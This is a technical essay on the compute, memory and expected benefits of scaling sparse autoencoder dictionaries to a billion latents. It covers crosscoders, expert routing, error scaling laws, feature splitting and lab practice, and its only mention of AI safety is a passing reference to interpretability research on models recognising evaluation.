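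Unusually large activations caused these failures, not rare concepts. Still, the same tests give some reason to worry about rare latents. In a variant with learned thresholds, 8-bit rounding erased most of the small threshold updates, and the dictionary ended up with about four times as many active latents. A latent that activates once in a billion tokens also gets very little gradient, and nobody has tested whether rounding would erase its updates too.

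### One dictionary for many layers

A lab could train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, instead of training overlapping dictionaries for neighboring layers. In the version that McDougall and colleagues trained for Gemma Scope 2, each latent reads from one layer and has a separate decoder direction for that layer and every later one. Cross-layer transcoders have the same structure.

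Sharing a crosscoder among layers saves compute only if the lab uses fewer latents in total. If it trained one crosscoder with 2³⁰ latents shared among Llama's 126 layers, the encoder would score a billion latents per token instead of 135 billion, and R would fall from 70 to 0.6.

Memory use would fall much less. A latent at the first layer would need 126 decoder directions and a latent at the last layer only one, for an average of 63.5. With the encoder row included, the average latent would have about 64.5 × d parameters, compared with 2 × d in an ordinary dictionary. The crosscoder would take up 18 PB, a quarter of the 71 PB for separate dictionaries, even though it would have less than a hundredth as many latents.

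If the lab instead kept the same number of latents per layer, the parameter count would grow quadratically, as it did for Zhuo and colleagues with Qwen3-8B. Their transcoder had about 1.2 million latents in total, which works out to 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model itself. They say the cost kept them from training a larger one.

The decoder can be split among GPUs so that each holds some of the dimensions of every decoder direction, instead of all the dimensions for some of the latents. The GPUs then don't have to sum full reconstructions. This made each step 1.9 times faster even with dense multiplication, so it accounts for much of the 2.9-fold speedup.

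Even with sparse kernels and heavy sharding, Google limited its cross-layer transcoders to the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The crosscoders for larger models cover only four layers each. A similar crosscoder on every tenth layer of Llama would cover 13 layers and average 8 × d parameters per latent. With 2³⁰ shared latents, it would take up 2.3 PB and still have an R of 0.6.

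McDougall and colleagues also saved training time by starting the crosscoder from trained single-layer dictionaries. They selected latents layer by layer, beginning with the earliest, and removed the most similar ones in later layers so that the crosscoder wouldn't start with several copies of the same concept. They then trained the whole crosscoder, gradually reducing the number of active latents. The decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer latents were already good approximations. A billion-latent project would still need to train the single-layer dictionaries first.

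Sharing latents also assumes that features persist from layer to layer. At the first of the 13 layers, only a thirteenth of the latents, about 83 million, would be available. If the model already represents many rare concepts at that layer, the crosscoder would miss most of them there.

### Fewer latents and fewer tokens

A lab that cares mainly about biological weapons or deception doesn't need latents for every coffee shop in San Francisco. It could train a small dictionary on text about the subject it cares about. An informal experiment on Google's Gemma 2B compared three ways to do this, using between 1 and 10 million tokens of textbooks on each subject:

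- Fine-tune a general dictionary on the textbooks.
- Train a new small dictionary on the textbooks alone.
- Train a small dictionary on the errors that the general dictionary makes on the textbooks.

The first two preserved slightly more of the model's performance on the textbooks. But fine-tuning barely changed the general dictionary's latents, so it produced almost no new ones. The dictionary trained on the errors learned latents that were rarer in ordinary web text and less like the general dictionary's. In a blind comparison on math and biology, human raters also judged its latents more specific to the subject.

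For Llama, this would be extremely cheap. Suppose a lab trained a dictionary with a million latents at every layer on 2.5 billion tokens about one subject, which is about as many tokens per latent as OpenAI used. With sparse kernels, the total would be:

training = 126 × 2 × 1.05 million × 16,384 × 2.5 billion = 1.1 × 10²² FLOP

running Llama = 8.1 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 billion = 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

Together these use compute equal to 0.03% of Llama's pretraining, or $13,000–27,000 at the GPU prices used earlier. A hundred subjects would take about 3%. Finding the text would probably be harder than paying for the GPUs. There may not be 2.5 billion tokens about deception, and synthetic text might not activate the same features.

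Anthropic's test of rare concepts left open whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's own training data matters. The experiment suggests that it does, because small dictionaries found concepts that are rare in web text once those concepts became common in the training text. Anthropic has also tried adding specialized text to a general dictionary's training data. But every version of this approach requires someone to choose the subjects in advance, so a lab can't count on it to find unexpected latents like the one for internal conflict in Claude.

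Learning each feature from fewer examples would help with unknown subjects as well. Templeton and colleagues hoped to do this with gradients, in a design called an attribution SAE. An ordinary dictionary learns only from the activation vector, in which a rare feature may be a small component. The gradient shows which directions in that vector affect the model's output. If a rare feature strongly affects the output, it should stand out more in the gradient than in the vector.

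Computing gradients would roughly double the compute for collecting activations, from 1.3% to 2.6% of pretraining for one pass over 597 billion tokens. If using gradients reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of ten, R would fall from 70 to 7. That reduction is only a hope so far, because Templeton and colleagues reported no measured saving.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a dictionary that learns a whole subspace for a feature instead of splitting it into many latents. Under simplifying assumptions, estimating one subspace can take fewer examples than finding every piece of a split feature. This would help more with features such as the days of the week than with a concept that has a single direction and appears once in a billion tokens.

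Labs can also use fewer tokens on later versions of a model by fine-tuning existing dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3, starting from their base-model dictionaries, and the fine-tuned dictionaries converged faster than ones trained from scratch. However, the textbook experiment suggests that fine-tuned latents may stay close to the old ones and miss features that the new version has gained.

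### Combining the savings

The table shows the projected effect of each combination with a billion latents at every layer of Llama, or a billion shared latents for a crosscoder. All rows assume sparse kernels. R is lower if tokens grow as n^0.65 than if they grow in proportion to n.

| Savings | R | Memory for the full set | Tested together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse kernels only | 70–300 | 71 PB | Starting point |
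| 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimizer state | 70–300 | 27 PB | Yes, up to 1 million latents |
| 64 experts | 1.1–4.7 | 71 PB | Single method |
| 64 experts and a factorized encoder | 0.7–2.8 | 57 PB | Yes, with 8 experts |
| Hierarchy with 64 sublatents per parent | 1.1–4.7 | 10 PB | Single method |
| 64 experts, one dictionary per ten layers | 0.1–0.5 | 7.3 PB | No |
| Crosscoder over 13 layers | 0.6–2.4 | 2.3 PB | Yes, over 4 layers |
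| Crosscoder over 13 layers, 64 experts, 8-bit optimizer state | 0.01–0.04 | 0.8 PB | No |

Kurochkin and colleagues tested experts with a factorized encoder and found that the combination matched the plain Switch version in most configurations. This is encouraging, but the test applied only the smaller of the two savings at full strength, and the dictionaries had at most 65,536 latents.

The estimate in the last row is implausibly optimistic. It multiplies the savings from methods that nobody has combined, and several of these methods reduce quality in ways that could compound. For example, a crosscoder latent has to work for many layers, so a router would have to send each token to an expert that suits all of them.

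Using the savings measured at equal error gives a less optimistic estimate. If 64 experts save a factor of ten and the lab trains one dictionary for every ten layers, R is between 0.7 and 3. If OpenAI's 40 billion tokens were also too low a starting point, as seems likely, R could be four times higher, between 3 and 12. That is still a large project, but far closer to the cost of pretraining than the original estimate of 70 to 300.

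None of the combinations in the table reduces the number of tokens, so running Llama to collect activations would still take 1.3–5.5% of pretraining compute even in a single pass. In the last row, that is more compute than training the dictionary would take.

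## What a larger dictionary would add

OpenAI's scaling laws predict that a dictionary with 2³⁰ latents would reconstruct GPT-4's activations only slightly better than one with 16.8 million. Training 64 times as many latents would lower the normalised reconstruction error from about 0.30 to 0.25. This measure is the squared error of the rebuilt activations divided by that of always predicting the mean.

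Even a small reduction in error could be worthwhile if the extra latents represented rare concepts, because omitting a rare concept barely increases the error. For example, if a concept appears once in a billion tokens and accounts for 1/32 of the activation there, leaving it out adds only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to the error.

### Error and compute

Gao and colleagues fitted one law to dictionaries that reached the lowest error possible for a fixed amount of compute:

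error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

The error is 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is the compute for one layer's dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. More compute can't bring the error below 0.09. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, C^(−0.084) is 2.63, so the error is 0.09 + 0.056 × 2.63, or 0.24.

| Compute for one layer, as a share of GPT-4's | Predicted error | Distance beyond the data |
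|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.41 | Within the data |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.24 | Near the upper end |
| One thousandth | 0.19 | About 100 times |
| Equal to GPT-4's | 0.15 | About 100,000 times |
| Ten times GPT-4's | 0.14 | About a million times |

Even if a lab used as much compute on one layer's dictionary as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4, about 15% of the variance would remain unexplained. Ten times as much compute removes only 18% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 3,800 times as much. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the data by more than the data's full range, so they are rough guesses at best.

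### Error and width

The other law describes dictionaries that trained until they converged. It depends on the width n and on k, the number of active latents per token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, this simplifies to:

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

As the dictionary grows from 16.8 million to 2³⁰ latents, the first term falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the total from 0.30 to 0.25. The table also gives the law's predictions for 128 active latents.

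| Latents | Error, 32 active | Error, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 268 million | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 2³⁰ | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Raising the number of active latents to 128 at OpenAI's width would lower the error more than making the dictionary 64 times wider. It would also add almost nothing to the training compute, nearly all of which goes to scoring the latents. The wider dictionary would take about 950 times as much compute if its token budget grew as n^0.65. But with 128 active latents, researchers would have four times as many to read for each token, and Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns explained latents less well when more were active.

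All the dictionaries in OpenAI's plot of this law had fewer than a million latents. The prediction for 16.8 million therefore extrapolates by a factor of at least 17, and the one for 2³⁰ by a factor of more than 1,000. OpenAI's largest dictionary isn't a proper test of the law because its training stopped before it converged.

The two laws also give different floors. The width law gives a floor of 0.20 with 32 active latents and still 0.16 with 512, the most that OpenAI plotted. The compute law gives 0.09. At least one of these floors must be wrong, and only much larger runs could show which.

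### Why some error may remain

Gao and colleagues initially expected the error to have no floor, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can copy its input perfectly, but their fits were substantially better with one. They suspect that activations contain a mixture of more and less structured components, perhaps including pure noise. They tested this by training dictionaries on random 768-dimensional vectors, the same width as GPT-2 small's residual stream. With n latents, error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for real GPT-2 activations. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and 34 million times as many for noise.

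Curvature may also cause reconstruction error. A few active latents can only combine into a flat patch, so if activations lie on a curved surface, part of each vector lies outside the patch. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces, using dictionaries with 256 to 4,096 latents. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. For surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in error with 4,096 latents, while the number of dimensions explained 23%.

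In their analysis of Gemma 2, the benefit of extra width also varied by layer. It peaked about five sixths of the way through the model, the same relative depth at which OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionaries, and was smaller in the middle layers. A lab that applied the exponent from OpenAI's width law to every layer would probably overestimate the benefit of spending more on width.

### The effect on GPT-4's predictions

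Reconstruction error doesn't show how much of a model's ability a dictionary preserves. Gao and colleagues found that when the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that 10% is nearly seven times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. GPT-4 therefore remains capable with the reconstructions, but it loses the benefit of the other 90% of its compute.

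The same dictionary scores a nearly perfect 98.2% on an older measure, where 0% is the performance of the model with its activations all set to zero and 100% is that of the original model. Even a poor reconstruction scores high on this scale because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so the comparison with pretraining compute is much more informative.

Gao and colleagues found that the added prediction loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error when only the dictionary's width changed. They gave no exponent, so this rough projection uses two plausible values, 1 and 2. A billion latents would lower the reconstruction error by 16%. With an exponent of 1, the added loss would also fall by 16%. If each doubling of pretraining compute lowers a model's loss by about the same amount, the reduction in effective compute would shrink from a factor of 10 to a factor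 of 10^0.84, or 6.9. GPT-4 would then predict text about as well as a model trained with about 15% of its compute. With an exponent of 2, the figure is 20%.

Those figures are for a reconstruction at one layer. If a lab replaced the activations at every layer with reconstructions, the errors would probably accumulate and make the model's predictions worse. Zaher and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a reconstruction can raise a model's loss several times as much as a random change of the same size to the activations.

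### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily capture more features. It may just split one feature among several latents, as Anthropic's may have done with a feature for San Francisco.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that some splitting is unavoidable when a feature spans more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active for it at once and the dictionary has to reach a low error. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. With two latents active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, one for each direction along the two axes. With only one active, the dictionary needs 32 latents around the circle to keep the squared error below 1% everywhere. For points on the surface of an ordinary sphere, it needs at least 400.

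Giving a dictionary more active latents doesn't reliably stop features from splitting. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a design whose units are blocks of directions, which should suit features with several dimensions. In an artificial dataset with 128 features, some features still split across several blocks, even when the dictionary also had 128 blocks. Each example contained four features, and when the dictionary could use eight blocks at once, every feature was split.

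### Curved surfaces and missing features

Splitting would be fairly harmless if a wider dictionary also found new features at a steady rate. Michaud and colleagues worked out when it might not. They treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features so as to minimise the total loss:

total loss = sum over features of p_i × L_i(n_i)

Here p_i is how often feature i occurs, n_i is the number of latents that represent it, and L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on that feature. If a feature is a single direction, a second latent does not reduce that loss.

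A feature that lies on a curved surface can keep absorbing latents that cover it ever more finely, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. They assume that frequency falls with a feature's rank i, and loss with the number of latents, as follows:

p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α))

L_i(n) = n^(−β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, latents accumulate on common surfaces and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The dictionary's error keeps falling in both cases, so a lab couldn't detect the problem from the error alone.

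In the simulation where 100 million latents found only three million features, α was 0.5, β was far lower, and only the most common feature was curved.

When n latents are already on the surface, the next one lowers the surface's loss by about β × n^(−(1+β)). A latent for a new feature of rank i would instead lower the loss by i^(−1.5). With β at 0.05 and n at 100 million, the two reductions are equal when i is 2.9 million, so the dictionary never represents rarer features. With 2³⁰ latents, the cutoff rises to about 15 million features, roughly the number of live latents in OpenAI's dictionary.

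### Whether this happens in practice

Real dictionaries are probably not this bad, but the gain from a larger dictionary depends on α and β, and nobody has measured either well. The table shows how many times more features a dictionary 64 times as wide would find if β is 0.05.

| α | Basis | Growth in features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The simulation | 18 times |
| 0.34 | A scaling law for language models | 26 times |
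| 0.07 | Another scaling law for language models | 59 times |
| 0 | Zipf's law | 64 times |

The two middle values assume that features are the units behind the scaling of language models themselves, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative.

They also estimated α from how often the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries activate. Frequency fell with rank as i^(−0.57) in one and i^(−0.74) in the other, and they inferred an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. That would put these dictionaries safely on the good side of the threshold, provided that latents match features one to one, which feature splitting could easily prevent.

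The value of β depends on the shape of the surface. Dictionaries trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a β of roughly 0.05, and some dictionaries used at least 10,000 latents on higher-dimensional spheres. Every point in those tests was the same distance from the center. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could differ in strength, improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. A dictionary would then use about 16 latents on an eight-dimensional feature, which is trivial at this scale. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against the failure occurring.

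They also looked for tiling in real dictionaries. Latents that finely tile a surface should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbors, but few latents in Gemma Scope did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one they examined, those neighbors were dead. A dictionary for Inception-v1, an image model, had many more near-duplicates. These could be simple duplicates rather than tiling, since the dictionary's L1 penalty does little to prevent duplication.

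Newer evidence shows that language-model dictionaries do spread curved features over too many latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of dictionary on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 33,000 or 66,000 latents. They picked curved features such as years, colors and temperatures, and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each one. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the feature occupied. Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

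Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that many partly redundant latents share a feature and no small group captures all of it. Dilution makes individual latents harder to interpret and may explain why changing a single latent often fails to steer a model smoothly. But using more latents than necessary to represent years is very different from using 97 million on one surface. The experiment covered only a twofold range of widths, so it can't show whether dilution crowds out rare features as a dictionary grows.

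Researchers can recover some diluted features by grouping latents that activate together. Bhalla and colleagues used this method to find a previously unknown feature that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method unreliable for now because latents with mixed meanings blur the groups. A billion-latent dictionary would need some grouping like this before anyone could make sense of it.

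### Evidence that wider dictionaries are better

The strongest evidence for width is still that Anthropic's larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements, cities and animals. OpenAI's quality measures also generally improved with the total number of latents. Three of them go beyond reconstruction:

- How well the best single latent predicts the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment.
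- How well short text patterns predict when a latent activates.
- How few of the model's outputs change when researchers remove one latent.

Most of these results come from GPT-2 small, so they are weak evidence about billion-latent dictionaries on frontier models. Gao and colleagues also ran the classification tests on GPT-4 dictionaries with about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents. Scores improved during training and were higher than those of individual residual-stream dimensions. But in the largest dictionary, latents that matched the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, or 600 per latent. If a dictionary with 2³⁰ latents needed the same number per latent, it would take 640 billion tokens to reach that point, which is more than the total budget under the n^0.65 rule.

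The tests based on text patterns can give high scores to explanations that are too broad, and this problem gets worse as dictionaries widen and latents become more specific. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that responds to "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" can still score well, because it catches every case where the unit is active and some measures do little to penalize false positives.

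Google's results are mildly encouraging. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B reconstructed activations better, with no significant effect on how interpretable the latents were. Latents that activated less often were also slightly easier for a language model to explain. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that wider dictionaries devote more latents to single, clear meanings, though at a diminishing rate.

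### Evidence for stopping

Goodfire's tests give the clearest case of width making no difference. chanind-goodfire tested 12 dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B on 113 classification tasks. The dictionaries had between 32,768 and 524,288 latents. The score was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 12 scored between 0.775 and 0.792, with no consistent gain from width or longer training. A classifier using the raw activations scored 0.926.

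This is good evidence that a lab shouldn't train a wider dictionary to classify familiar concepts, but weaker evidence about width in general. The smallest difference the benchmark could detect, 0.028, was larger than the whole spread among the dictionaries. The widest dictionaries also had very little training, about 220 to 1,700 tokens per latent, compared with 2,400 even in OpenAI's unfinished run.

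In those tests, a dictionary with 32,768 latents trained at full precision had 2.8 times as much error on the unusually large activations at the start of each text as on ordinary tokens. With 131,072 latents, the ratio was 17. A wider dictionary can therefore fit its training data better while becoming less reliable on unusual inputs.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier benchmarks that larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but that their performance on practical tasks often levels off or gets worse. When researchers have labeled examples, simple classifiers on the raw activations often do at least as well as dictionaries. Dictionaries are most clearly useful because they can reveal structure nobody has labeled.

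That advantage is also the main argument for a billion latents, and the usual benchmarks hardly test it because they use concepts that researchers already know and can easily find examples of. A better test would repeat Anthropic's rare-name experiment at greater width and also check whether the new latents matched concepts that nobody had thought to look for. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a dictionary with 268 million latents would cost between $2 million and $12 million, depending on how its token budget grew. Such a dictionary would be 16 times as wide as OpenAI's, which should be enough to tell whether rare concepts keep appearing.

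### What laboratories use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the goal that would justify a billion latents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's shift to problems on which it can measure progress. In a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. In that work, adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

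McDougall and colleagues were less excited about inventing new designs but remained interested in using dictionaries to debug strange behavior. Bhalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's work from 2025 as an example of dictionaries helping to debug deployed models. That work and Goodfire's dictionary for Kimi K2 show that researchers use dictionaries on very large models, but not that they need anything close to a billion latents.

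Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends fairly narrow dictionaries, with about 262,000 latents, for most people studying a model's behavior. The widest dictionaries in the release have about a million latents, 1/32 as many as the one Anthropic trained in 2024. Google put its effort into covering every layer of five model sizes, in both base and chat versions.
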